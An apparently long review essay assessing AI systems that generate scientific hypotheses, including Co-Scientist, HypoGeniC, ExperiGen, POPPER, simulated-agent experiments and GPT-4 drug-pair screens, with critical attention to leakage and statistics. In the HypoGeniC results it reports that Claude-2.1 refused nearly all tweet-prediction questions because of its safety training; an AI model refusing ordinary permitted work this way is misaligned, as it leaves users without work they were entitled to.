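In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), the question was what molecular mechanism allows the same cf-PICI to appear in different species, and why other islands and similar elements do not spread as easily. Co-Scientist produced a ranked list of hypotheses in two days. The top one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages. Co-Scientist also suggested studying the adapter and connector, two proteins the team already knew to determine which tails a shell could use.

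*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses. It appeared in *Cell*, which also published the experiments. One hypothesis, that the islands might move by conjugation (direct transfer between bacteria), was new to Penadés and Costa, and they have begun to investigate it. Another, that shells without tails could enter bacteria, contradicted the team's experiments, which had already shown that tails were necessary.

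### What the earlier papers gave away

The *New Scientist* article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* objected that Co-Scientist had received the group's 2023 paper on how this family of islands "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". When they published it, the researchers thought that an island could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The article suggests that Co-Scientist may have found the answer by missing this apparent limitation.

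Penadés acknowledged to *New Scientist* that "everything was already published, but in different bits." But he argued that the pieces alone were not enough, since other AI systems failed to find the answer from the same information. Some failed even when they had the paper describing the answer. One came close, proposing that the islands use a single kind of tail that works on many species. These failures show that the answer was hard for other models to find, but they don't show how much of Co-Scientist's answer came from the 2023 paper. The team could have tested this by running Co-Scientist again without that paper.

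The match was also incomplete, although *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature*, states that the hypothesis "precisely matched the primary discovery". The hypothesis matched the general idea that different tails explain the wide range of species. It did not include the discovery that went beyond the 2023 paper, that shells leave the cell without tails and join them outside, which was the step that had held the researchers back for years. According to Penadés, Co-Scientist did not specify where or when the shells acquired their tails, and he described its answer as "crap" when the team asked about this.

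The team also ran a second test with an unpublished answer, and Co-Scientist got it wrong. It was asked why plasmids, small rings of DNA in bacteria, lack the sequences that would let phages package and carry them. The team had concluded that spreading too easily would be bad for a plasmid. Co-Scientist's hypotheses instead followed most of the literature, which treats plasmids as selfish. Penadés described them in The Cognitive Revolution as "pretty cool" but wrong. One success and one failure are too few to estimate a success rate.

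The tail hypothesis was recovered, because the experiments came first, and the design could not have shown a new prediction to be false. The review *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* nevertheless lists it as "experimentally validated". The BBC headline *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* also makes an uneven comparison, because the years included the experiments that established the answer. Costa guessed that a correct suggestion at the start might still have cut the share of failed experiments from 90% to 50% and saved six months to a year.

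### How leakage survives a cut-off date

A model could have had access to a finding before its official date, because results often appear in preprints, conference abstracts or patents months before the journal article. The main idea can also appear in an earlier paper, as it did for the phage tails and for the LitLinker predictions that Kostoff checked.

The question can also leak the answer. Qi and colleagues took their background passages from the same papers as the hypotheses, so a passage could emphasise the facts that lead to the answer. If a paper reports that choirs improve sleep by making bedtimes regular, a summary of its background will probably mention bedtimes, but the scientists who did the study may have had to discover that bedtimes mattered. The questions in BioVerge and TruthHypo reveal even more, because they name two terms and so show the system where to look.

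Finally, part of the system may be newer than the cut-off. Companies update models, and databases gain new entries and corrections. Qi and colleagues note that continuous updates make it hard to trace what ChatGPT has learned. Blocking recent PubMed articles doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Recent knowledge can also affect an old model's results if researchers choose its prompts or settings after seeing which ones recover the right findings.

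A clean test would start before anyone knows the answers. Researchers would save a fixed copy of the model, its graph and its documents, then publish a complete, dated list of hypotheses. People who don't know the results would write the questions, perhaps about trials already under way. Before the choir trial ends, for example, the system would have to predict whether the singers will wake less often, and by how much. The same questions would go to human experts, to the model without its graph or search tools, and to a simple program that always predicts the most common result.

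The set would include trials that found no effect, so a system couldn't succeed by always predicting an effect. Judges who don't know where each hypothesis came from would decide what counts as a match, using rules written in advance. Hypotheses that no study has addressed would stay on the list as unknown, and researchers could test a random sample of them to estimate how many true hypotheses the comparison had missed.

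## Behavioural and social science: hypotheses tested on data

Researchers who study behaviour have large collections of reviews, posts and clicks, so they can test a generated hypothesis immediately instead of waiting for a later paper to confirm it. Most of these tests look for a predictive association, where knowing one thing helps to predict another. This differs from a causal effect, where changing the first thing would change the second. If choir members sleep better than other people, membership helps to predict who sleeps well, but joining a choir might not help a poor sleeper.

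### Patterns that predict

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, presented HypoGeniC, a program in which a language model proposes patterns in labelled examples and keeps those that predict the labels well. One of its tasks was to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. The model starts with a few labelled reviews and writes hypotheses about them, for example that genuine reviews are more likely to mention weddings or other special occasions. It then uses its best hypotheses to classify the remaining training reviews one at a time, and updates each hypothesis's score:

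r = (correct predictions / n) + α √(log t / n)

Here n is the number of reviews on which the model has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of reviews so far, and α sets the size of a bonus for hypotheses with few trials. If α is 0.5 and t is 100, a hypothesis that was right on 45 of 60 reviews scores about 0.89, while one that was right on 7 of 10 scores about 1.04. The second is less accurate so far but is tried again because ten reviews are too few to judge it. Reviews that several hypotheses misclassify go into a pool, and once the pool holds ten, the model writes new hypotheses to explain them.

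The other two real-world tasks were to pick which of two headlines got more clicks and which of two tweets got more retweets. Zhou and colleagues used up to 200 training examples and 300 test examples per task. For comparison, they gave the same language models three labelled examples and no hypotheses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get about 50%.

| Task | Claude-2.1, examples only | Claude-2.1, HypoGeniC | Mixtral, examples only | Mixtral, HypoGeniC | GPT-3.5, examples only | GPT-3.5, HypoGeniC |
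|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 75.3 | 56.3 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 60.7 |
| Headlines | 60.0 | 61.3 | 55.3 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| Tweets | 0.3 | 62.0 | 48.7 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 |

The average gains were 13.9 percentage points for reviews, 3.3 for headlines and 24.9 for tweets. The tweet figure is misleading because Claude-2.1's safety training made it refuse nearly all the questions when it had only examples. Without Claude-2.1, the average gain is 6.5 points. At the 95% level, the gains were significant only for reviews and tweets, and only with Claude-2.1 and Mixtral. HypoGeniC's scores are the best from all the settings the team tried, which probably makes them a little too high.

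The scores depend heavily on which model applies the hypotheses. In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5's hypotheses about reviews led to 57.3% accuracy when GPT-3.5 applied them and 75.3% when Claude-2.1 did. A low score may therefore mean that the model applied a good hypothesis badly. The hypotheses did at least as well on reviews from other websites and four cities as on the original ones, while the accuracy of RoBERTa, which was trained directly on the labels, fell from 84% to 73%. This suggests that the patterns were not specific to the original 20 Chicago hotels.

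A reliable pattern may not be causal. For example, adding a mention of a wedding to an invented review would not make the review genuine. The headlines came from an experiment in which their publisher showed different versions to different readers. The experiment can show that one version attracted more clicks than another, but the versions differed in many ways, sometimes including the picture. A hypothesis that vivid language attracts clicks therefore still describes only an association, because nobody varied vividness alone.

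*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added published theory to HypoGeniC. A language model summarises relevant papers, and the system revises its hypotheses by alternating between these summaries and the examples it got wrong. Another version takes half of its final hypotheses from the literature and half from the data, because selecting them only by their score on the training data can discard published ideas that would work better on other data.

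Across five datasets, combining literature and data improved accuracy on data from new settings by 3.37% over hypotheses from data alone, 15.75% over hypotheses from literature alone, and 8.97% over giving the model a few examples. Hypotheses from literature alone therefore did worse than a few examples, and the literature contributed much less than the data.

Liu and colleagues also gave the hypotheses to people, whose accuracy rose by 7.44% in spotting deceptive reviews and by 14.19% in spotting text written by AI. This is useful evidence that the hypotheses contain information people can apply themselves, but it still concerns prediction.

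### When most hypotheses are false

A language model can write 100 hypotheses in minutes. Suppose only 5 are true and each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. With a threshold of p < 0.05, the tests should support 5 × 0.8 = 4 true hypotheses and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 false ones. More than half of the supported hypotheses would be false, even if the researchers did every test correctly.

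One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Another is to test the successful hypotheses again on separate data. The table shows the expected results for the same 100 hypotheses.

| Procedure | True hypotheses supported | False hypotheses supported | Share of supported hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, p < 0.05 | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
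| One test, p < 0.0005 (Bonferroni) | about 1.2 | about 0.05 | 96% |
| Two tests on separate data, each p < 0.05 | 3.2 | about 0.24 | 93% |

The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false positives, but it cuts the power of a typical test from 80% to about 25%. A second test keeps more of the true hypotheses but requires more data.

Neither remedy helps with confounding, in which a third factor produces the association. For example, good health might produce the association between choirs and sleep. A confounded association is real, so it will probably appear again in new data.

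### ExperiGen's search

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system that looks for confounding as it refines a hypothesis. One of its tasks was to predict a US politician's party from speeches in Congress. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was associated with Republicans, and an earlier system, HypotheSAEs, had accepted it as a sign of party. ExperiGen found that the majority party used the phrase about 3.2 times as often as the minority, and that about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once it accounted for which party had the majority, the association with Republicans almost disappeared. The association reversed in a Congress with a Democratic majority, so ExperiGen rejected the hypothesis.

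The system has two language-model agents. The Generator proposes a hypothesis that seems plausible and differs from those already accepted. The Experimenter turns it into something measurable, writes code to test it, and returns a p-value, an effect size and suggestions. It can also have a language model label the data, for example by marking which arguments contain a concession. The Generator then revises the hypothesis, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of steps. If a version passes, it joins the list of accepted hypotheses, and the Generator starts on a different one.

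ExperiGen applies the Bonferroni correction within each cycle. With four steps, a hypothesis needs a p-value below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. But the correction doesn't account for the other cycles. If 30 independent cycles each have a 5% chance of accepting a false hypothesis, there is a 79% chance that at least one will do so. The Generator also makes each revision based on results from the same data, which can make p-values too low. The hypotheses therefore needed a check on separate data, and Sengupta and colleagues' final counts include only those that remained significant in held-out examples after another Bonferroni correction.

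They tested ExperiGen on ten tasks, five of them from *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hypothesis generation. The table gives results for five of the ten tasks, with GPT-4o making the predictions. The accuracy figures for the first three are for data from a different setting.

| Task | ExperiGen accuracy | HypoGeniC accuracy | Accuracy with a few examples | Significant hypotheses, ExperiGen | Significant hypotheses, HypoGeniC |
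|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | 85.2% | 77.7% | 75.8% | 18 | 6 |
| Headline clicks | 66.5% | 62.5% | 62.9% | 21 | 3 |
| Stress in Reddit posts | 80.8% | 67.2% | 81.6% | 16 | 4 |
| Party of a speaker | 79.4% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 20 | 5 |
| Persuasion on Reddit | 77.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 16 | 4 |

ExperiGen beat HypoGeniC on all five, although for stress, prompting with a few examples worked slightly better than either. Their counts of significant hypotheses are less comparable, because ExperiGen selects hypotheses by significance and HypoGeniC selects them by accuracy. In a separate set of runs, the team tested ExperiGen with both selection methods. Switching from significance to accuracy reduced its count of significant hypotheses for deceptive reviews from 16 to 5, but lowered its accuracy only from 85.1% to 80.3%. Good predictions evidently do not require many individually well-supported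 hypotheses.

Data scientists reviewed the accepted hypotheses and rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20–25% of those from earlier methods. A rejected hypothesis is not necessarily false, but reviewers can spot confounding that a p-value does not reveal.

The Experimenter makes many mistakes. Sengupta and colleagues gave it 20 hypotheses from published studies, sorted by how hard they were to test. With Qwen3-32B, the model ExperiGen normally uses, it validated 70% of the easy ones, 60% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones. With o3, a stronger model, the rates were 90%, 80% and 70%. The test measures how often the Experimenter misses published effects, but not how often it accepts false ones.

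ExperiGen analysed Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. It found that the first reply succeeded 19.9% of the time and later replies 9.5%. Quick replies remained more successful after it accounted for 12 features of reply quality. But people who reply quickly may differ in other ways, such as choosing topics they know well, so this does not show that replying sooner would make a given person more persuasive. One of the final hypotheses, that replies work best between 30 minutes and two hours after the post, also contradicts an earlier step of the analysis, which found that success declined steadily with time and that there was no best window.

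Five professors each rated five of ten randomly chosen hypotheses about persuasion, giving 25 ratings. They judged the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel in 88% of the ratings and worth pursuing in 76%. The abstract mistakenly describes the 25 ratings as 25 hypotheses and gives the second figure as 70%. Nobody has tested the ten hypotheses in an experiment.

### E-values and POPPER

ExperiGen has to fix the number of steps in advance because that number determines how far it lowers the threshold. A researcher who keeps running tests until one gives p < 0.05 will eventually get that result, even if every hypothesis is false. POPPER, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, uses e-values to avoid this problem. It tests hypotheses that people or other systems supply and doesn't generate its own.

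An e-value measures the evidence against the null hypothesis, which is usually that there is no effect. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. The payout can't be negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, it averages at most one dollar. A researcher can reinvest the payout in further tests, multiplying the e-values to get the total. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever reaches $10 is at most one in ten, however many tests there are. The researcher can therefore stop at any time and reject the null hypothesis if the total is at least 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false positive.

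POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. In the paper's example κ is evidently 0.5, so e = 0.5/√p. The hypothesis is that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. With α at 0.1, the total has to reach 10.

- The first test looked for physical contact between ZAP70 and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway. Its p-value was 1.0, which gives an e-value of 0.5.
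- Another test found that the activity of ZAP70 was correlated with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. The p-value was 0.0088, which gives 5.33 and raises the total to 2.67.
- A test of inherited variants that affect ZAP70's activity gave no p-value.
- A test of rare variants in ZAP70 gave a p-value of 0.00047, or an e-value of about 23.

Multiplying the three available e-values gives about 61, but the reported total is 30.78, apparently because POPPER gave the test without a p-value an e-value of 0.5. Both totals are well above the threshold of 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

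One language-model agent designs the tests and another runs them. The designer sees each dataset's column names but not its values, so it cannot choose a test based on what the data show. A relevance check then discards tests that are not relevant enough to the hypothesis.

Huang and colleagues evaluated POPPER on 86 published hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, a collection that includes sociology and economics, and on two sets of biological hypotheses. They measured false positives by shuffling the values in each column to remove any real relationship. They set α at 0.1, so at most 10% of the tests on shuffled data should have been positive.

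| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER stayed near or below the limit, with power between 58% and 64%. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, it did about as well as nine computational biologists and was 9.7 times faster, but the comparison was too small to rule out a difference in accuracy.

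These error rates depend on the language model. False positives on the interleukin-2 set rose to 78% when Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mathematics guarantees the limit only if the p-values are valid and each test is relevant to the hypothesis.

The correlation between ZAP70 and interleukin-2 genes shows how the second condition can fail. Immune cells use both, so tissues with more immune cells tend to have more activity in both, even if ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2. The small p-value is good evidence of an association but much weaker evidence of regulation. Shuffling the data removes all associations, including confounded ones, so POPPER's measured error rates do not include this kind of mistake.

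POPPER also limits errors for each hypothesis separately. If it tested the 100 hypotheses in the earlier example and performed as it did on DiscoveryBench, it would accept about 3 of the 5 true ones and 10 of the 95 false ones, so only about a quarter of the accepted hypotheses would be true. A Bonferroni correction would raise the required total from 10 to 1,000, and the evidence for ZAP70 would fall far short of that. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false, to future work.

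### Experiments on simulated people

An experiment avoids confounding because the researcher sets the supposed cause. *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) describes a system that runs whole experiments automatically, but its subjects are copies of GPT-4 playing people.

The user gives the system a situation, such as "two people bargaining over a mug". GPT-4 proposes an outcome and possible causes, and the system arranges them as a structural causal model. Each arrow in the model determines what to vary in the experiment, what to measure and which coefficient to estimate, so the analysis is fixed before there are any results. The arrows in the psychology graph, by contrast, recorded what papers had claimed.

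For the mug, the outcome was whether the buyer and seller agreed on a price. The causes were the buyer's budget, the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller's attachment to the mug, on a five-step scale. The system used nine budgets, nine minimum prices and all five levels of attachment, and ran one conversation for each of the 405 combinations. The fitted equation was

D = k + 0.037B − 0.035M − 0.025L

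D is the probability of a deal, B the budget in dollars, M the minimum price in dollars, L the level of attachment, and k a constant. An extra dollar in the budget raised the probability of a deal by 3.7 percentage points on average, and an extra dollar on the minimum price lowered it by 3.5. Each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5 points, although the evidence for that effect was weaker (p = 0.044).

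These are causal effects on the simulated conversations, because the system set all three causes itself. But they may show little more than GPT-4 following instructions. If the budget and the minimum price both rise by $10, the equation predicts a change of only 2 points, so the prediction depends mostly on the gap between them. The budget was at least as high as the minimum price in 45 of the 81 combinations (56%), and the agents reached a deal in about half of the conversations. These results are roughly what one would expect if the agents usually made a deal when their instructions allowed it.

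Real buyers can walk away from a price they can afford, and sellers can change their minds about the lowest price they will take. The attachment coefficient describes how GPT-4 acts when told to love a mug, and people who do love one may act differently. Running more conversations would make the coefficients more precise but no more informative about people.

In a simulated bail hearing, each previous conviction raised bail by about $522. Manning and colleagues write in their introduction that remorseful defendants got lower bail, but in their results they call that effect unclear (p = 0.056). The number of cases the judge had already heard that day had no clear effect.

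They also asked GPT-4 to predict the results of the experiments without running them. It got the direction of 10 of the 12 effects right, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large. In a simulated auction, its predictions of the final price were typically off by about $93, while the standard theory, that the price will be close to the second-highest bidder's limit, was off by about $11. The simulations therefore produced information that GPT-4 could not give when asked directly. Their agreement with theory is weaker evidence about people, because bidding in a rising auction stops soon after the second-highest bidder drops out. Repeating the experiments with people would be a better test.

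### A trial on sign-up forms

Sengupta and colleagues tested one of ExperiGen's hypotheses in an experiment on people. They worked with a large consumer company that wanted more visitors to fill in the sign-up forms on its website. ExperiGen generated the hypothesis from records of past visits: horizontally centred forms with a soft shadow have 3.8 times the sign-up rate of other forms.

In 312,004 past sessions, 1.08% of visitors who saw such a form signed up, compared with 0.28% for all other forms. This is only an association. ExperiGen accounted for the type of page, the form's position and the date, but not for what the form offered, and the company might have used the centred design for its most attractive offers. The same analysis also gives a sign-up rate of 0.78% for off-centre forms, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless it covers only forms in the middle of the page.

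The team registered the hypothesis in advance, then randomly split the site's traffic evenly between the usual page and the new design. The new design brought in about 15,100 sign-ups, 344% more than the roughly 3,400 from the usual page (p < 0.000001).

Sengupta and colleagues don't report how many visitors were in the trial or what share of each group signed up. The total of 18,500 is the number of sign-ups, not the sample size. If 0.28% of visitors had signed up with the usual form, as in the earlier records, each group would have needed about 1.2 million visitors. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation for the result. With equal traffic and no effect, the two groups' sign-ups would rarely differ by more than about 400, and they differed by 11,700. But readers can't confirm that traffic was equal without the visitor numbers, and this matters because the change in layout appears to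 have such a large effect.

If the groups were equal, the trial is strong evidence that the new design caused more people to sign up. It doesn't show whether the centring, the shadow or some other difference between the pages was responsible. The company could test the two features separately by randomly showing each visitor a form with both, either one or neither. The trial also covered only one company's website, and many other sites may already use similar forms.

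The team tested only this one hypothesis in the field, although the abstract refers to a test of "LLM-generated hypotheses". One success can't show how often ExperiGen's hypotheses work, and the team didn't test hypotheses from another source, such as the company's own designers, for comparison.

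## Drug pairs and yeast: hypotheses tested in an automated laboratory

Two studies from Ross King's group (Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and the University of Cambridge) tested more hypotheses than the sign-up form trial and also reported the failures. In the first, GPT-4 proposed 16 drug pairs to use against breast cancer cells. In the second, a system that combines logic, statistics and a language model generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, and the team tested nine of them.

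### Twelve pairs of drugs

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would work together against MCF7, a line of breast cancer cells, while sparing MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. At least one drug in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug, and both had to be affordable and, preferably, approved in the United States. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs made up entirely of non-cancer drugs, including treatments for alcoholism, gout, malaria and high blood pressure.

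GPT-4 generated a one-sentence mechanism for each pair. One pair combined disulfiram, which treats alcoholism, with simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. GPT-4's hypothesis was that simvastatin would disrupt fatty patches in the cell membrane and so increase the chemical stress that disulfiram causes, until the cells died.

The team searched the cancer literature and found none of the 12 pairs, so they called them novel. But other researchers had already tested several of the individual drugs on MCF7 cells. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues also found some support in earlier papers for three of six pairs that scored well. GPT-4 may therefore have learned from its training data which drugs harm cancer cells, even if nobody had published the combinations.

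### Scoring a pair of drugs

The laboratory exposed both cell lines to a range of doses of each drug, alone and together, and measured how well the cells survived. A program called SynergyFinder 3.0 then calculated a "highest single agent" (HSA) score, which compares the pair with the better of its two drugs. If E₁ and E₂ are the percentages of growth that each drug prevents alone, and E₁₂ is the percentage they prevent together, then

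HSA score = E₁₂ − max(E₁, E₂)

The program averages this over all dose combinations. A positive score means that adding the second drug helped. This is easy to achieve, because two drugs that each do some good will often do slightly more together, even if neither makes the other more effective.

The Bliss score is stricter. It assumes that the drugs act independently, so the second drug can prevent only growth that the first has left. With the effects written as fractions,

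Bliss score = E₁₂ − (E₁ + E₂ − E₁E₂)

Suppose one drug prevents 40% of growth, another prevents 30%, and together they prevent 45%. The HSA score is 45 − 40 = +5, which counts as slight synergy. If the drugs acted independently, they would prevent 40% plus 30% of the remaining 60%, or 58%, so the Bliss score is 45 − 58 = −13, which counts as interference between the drugs.

The Sanger Institute's *MatrixExplorer Documentation*, a guide to a large set of drug-combination data, warns that the HSA score can't distinguish additive effects from synergy. In *SynergyFinder 3.0*, Ianevski, Giri and Aittokallio (2022) warn that researchers can easily come to favour whichever score best supports their hypothesis. They recommend checking the top pairs with a consensus score, which compares each pair's effect with the highest effect expected under any of three models, including HSA and Bliss.

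The choice of score can change how a drug pair's effect is classified. Załuska-Ogryzek, Wróblewska-Łuczka and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Antagonistic Interactions Between Cannabidiol and Temozolomide*, tested a cannabis compound with a chemotherapy drug on several tumour cell lines. In one line, the HSA score was 13.23, which they classed as synergy, but the Bliss score was 7.10 and the consensus score 0.95, which they classed as additive.

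Under the usual convention for SynergyFinder, a score above 10 indicates synergy, a score below −10 indicates antagonism, and a score in between indicates an additive effect (*Combining ReACp53 with Carboplatin to Target High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancers*). The table shows the HSA scores for GPT-4's drug pairs on the cancer cells. The tables in Abdel-Rehim and colleagues' paper contain no Bliss scores.

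| Pair | Role | First screen | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | Hypothesis | 4.83 | not retested |
| Simvastatin + disulfiram | Hypothesis | 3.29 | 4.75 |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | Hypothesis | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 | not retested |
| Furosemide + mebendazole | Hypothesis | 0.72 | not retested |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | Hypothesis | 0.60 | 1.08 |
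| Acarbose + itraconazole | Hypothesis | −1.36 | not retested |
| Disulfiram + sildenafil | Hypothesis | −1.63 | not retested |
| Allopurinol + chloroquine | Hypothesis | −1.87 | not retested |
| Celecoxib + quinacrine | Hypothesis | −2.21 | not retested |
| Fulvestrant + palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 | not retested |
| Memantine + niclosamide | Hypothesis | −2.61 | not retested |
| Disulfiram + cimetidine | Hypothesis | −3.06 | not retested |
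| Allopurinol + omeprazole | Negative control | −3.85 | not retested |
| Atorvastatin + metronidazole | Hypothesis | −4.84 | not retested |
| Diphenhydramine + cetirizine | Negative control | −9.25 | not retested |

Three of GPT-4's 12 pairs scored above both positive controls, as the paper's abstract reports. But every score in the table is between −10 and 10, so by the usual convention none of the pairs showed synergy. The 12 hypotheses averaged −0.47, so adding the second drug typically made no difference or slightly reduced the effect.

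The Bliss scores would be lower still for pairs in which both drugs work alone. The gap between the two scores is the weaker drug's effect multiplied by the share of growth that the stronger drug leaves. In the example above, that is 30% of 60%, or 18 points, so a pair with an HSA score of 4 could easily have a Bliss score below zero. If one drug does almost nothing alone, the two scores would be nearly the same.

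### Positive, negative and random comparisons

A positive control is a treatment already known to produce the effect, included to show that the test can detect it. GPT-4 chose the hypotheses and also the positive controls, which were drugs that doctors use against breast cancer. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues say it might have been wiser for them to choose the controls, although they thought GPT-4 did a fair job.

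These controls set a very low standard for synergy. Cyclophosphamide is a prodrug, which means the body has to convert it into its active form. The liver does most of this, so little conversion would be expected in a dish of breast cells. In the team's tests, cyclophosphamide alone had no significant effect on the cancer cells (p = 0.276). The first control was therefore close to doxorubicin on its own. Comparing a drug with itself gives an HSA score of about zero, so the control's score of 1.02 is roughly what one would expect.

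The other positive control, fulvestrant with palbociclib, scored −2.59, and nine of the 12 hypotheses beat it. The score measures only what the second drug adds, so a pair can kill most of the cells and still score close to zero if one of its drugs alone kills nearly as many. The nine pairs would therefore not necessarily treat breast cancer better than the control. A better positive control would be a pair that other laboratories had repeatedly found to be synergistic in MCF7 cells.

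The negative controls were pairs that GPT-4 expected to do nothing. Two inactive drugs should score close to zero, or slightly below it because the formula subtracts the larger of two imprecise measurements. Yet diphenhydramine and cetirizine, two antihistamines with no significant effect on the cancer cells individually, scored −9.25, almost twice as far from zero as GPT-4's best pair. Unless the antihistamines really interfere with each other, errors in the first screen could shift a score by several points, so a lead of two or three points over a control is weak evidence that a pair works better. The paper's tables give no confidence intervals for the scores.

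The study did not include random drug pairs for comparison. Five of GPT-4's 12 pairs had positive scores. If scores for arbitrary pairs scatter evenly around zero, a set of 12 will contain at least five positive scores about 81% of the time. The team could have checked GPT-4's choices by putting two more sets through the same screen. A set of randomly paired approved drugs would show whether GPT-4 did better than chance overall. The second set would shuffle GPT-4's own drugs into new pairs. If these scored as well as the originals, GPT-4 might have been good at picking drugs that harm cancer cells, but its reasons for combining them would have added nothing.

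The shuffled set would be particularly informative because 12 of the 18 non-control drugs harmed the cancer cells on their own. Disulfiram, which appears in four of the 12 pairs, halved the survival of MCF7 cells at 0.204 micromolar but did not halve that of the non-cancerous cells even at 25 micromolar. Many of the other drugs were less selective. When the team excluded the highest dose, 25 micromolar, six of the 18 drugs harmed the cancer cells and eight harmed the non-cancerous ones. GPT-4 had also chosen niclosamide, which was about 11 times as potent against the non-cancerous cells it was supposed to spare as against the cancer cells.

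The scores were somewhat better on this point, with seven of the 12 pairs having a higher HSA score in the cancer cells than in the non-cancerous ones. (The paper counts eight, apparently including a positive control.) A higher score means that the second drug added more effect in the cancer cells, but the pair may still have harmed the non-cancerous ones.

Even so, the study has more controls than much of the work on language models in science. *Commentary on the fundamentals and development of artificial intelligence models* says that researchers often report such work without rigorous evaluation. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, says that the experiments validated GPT-4's ability to generate novel hypotheses. It also notes that few studies compare such hypotheses with those of experts.

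### The second round

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for new pairs, which could now include the cancer drugs from the positive controls. It proposed four pairs, with these scores: disulfiram with fulvestrant (1.81), disulfiram with quinacrine (1.53), mebendazole with quinacrine (0.56), and disulfiram with mebendazole (−2.49).

Three of the four pairs scored above zero. The abstract reports this as the second round's success rate, but its first-round rate (three of 12) counts only pairs that beat the positive controls. Five of the 12 first-round pairs scored above zero. If feedback had made no difference and the eight positive scores had fallen at random among the 16 pairs, at least three would have landed in the second round about 28% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 learned from the first round.

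The team also retested three pairs from the first round, and all three scored above zero again. Disulfiram with simvastatin scored highest, at 4.75. Its best block of nine neighbouring dose combinations scored 10.58, the only score above 10 in the study. But the Sanger Institute's guide uses seven-by-seven dose grids, which contain 25 such blocks, and the best of 25 will usually look good even if the drugs don't interact. Whatever grid size King's group used, a fair test would specify the doses in advance and repeat the experiment at those doses.

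The team did not retest itraconazole with atenolol, so the pair's score of 4.83, the highest in the first round, remains a single result. This pair needed a retest more than any other, because the top score in a noisy screen is the most likely to be partly due to luck.

GPT-4's last set of suggestions, which the team did not test, included quinacrine with celecoxib. That pair had already scored −2.21 in the first round.

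Even the retested pairs have passed tests only in vitro, in one cancer cell line. Ianevski and colleagues point out that synergy depends heavily on cell type, and that such findings often fail to replicate in animals and patients. A useful next step would be to test the pairs in other breast cancer lines, preferably in another laboratory.

### Right predictions with wrong reasons

GPT-4 proposed that the antifungal drug itraconazole would damage the membranes of the cancer cells, and that atenolol would help by reducing stress signals. Itraconazole damages fungal membranes by stopping fungi from making ergosterol, which their membranes need, but human cells don't make ergosterol. GPT-4 answered correctly when the team asked whether mammalian cells make it, so the model could produce the relevant fact but didn't use it in the hypothesis.

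Other mechanisms have similar problems. GPT-4 suggested that cimetidine would help disulfiram by reducing stomach acid, and that furosemide would help mebendazole by reducing sodium reabsorption in the kidneys. Neither effect could occur in the experiment, which tested the drugs on breast cells in a dish. The cimetidine pair scored −3.06 and the furosemide pair scored 0.72.

The explanations for why the drugs would spare the non-cancerous cells were no better, because GPT-4 had simply negated its explanations for the cancer cells. The abstract of the 2024 preprint, *Scientific Hypothesis Generation by a Large Language Model*, called GPT-4's explanations "formulaic and unconvincing". The published abstract leaves out this criticism, although the paper still discusses the problem.

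The screen tested whether the drugs work together, but it didn't test GPT-4's explanations of why they would. Even if itraconazole and atenolol turn out to work together, GPT-4's explanation could still be wrong. It might have proposed a successful pair by luck, or because of a pattern in its training data, such as papers reporting that itraconazole slows tumour growth.

A wrong explanation can lead researchers to test the wrong drugs. If itraconazole worked by blocking ergosterol, other antifungals that block it should work too, and a laboratory that trusted this explanation could waste months testing them. Knowing the correct mechanism would help researchers choose doses and predict which patients might benefit. To test a mechanism, researchers have to either measure the intermediate step, for example by checking whether the drugs damage the cells' membranes, or block that step and see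 whether the effect disappears.

### When a hallucination is useful

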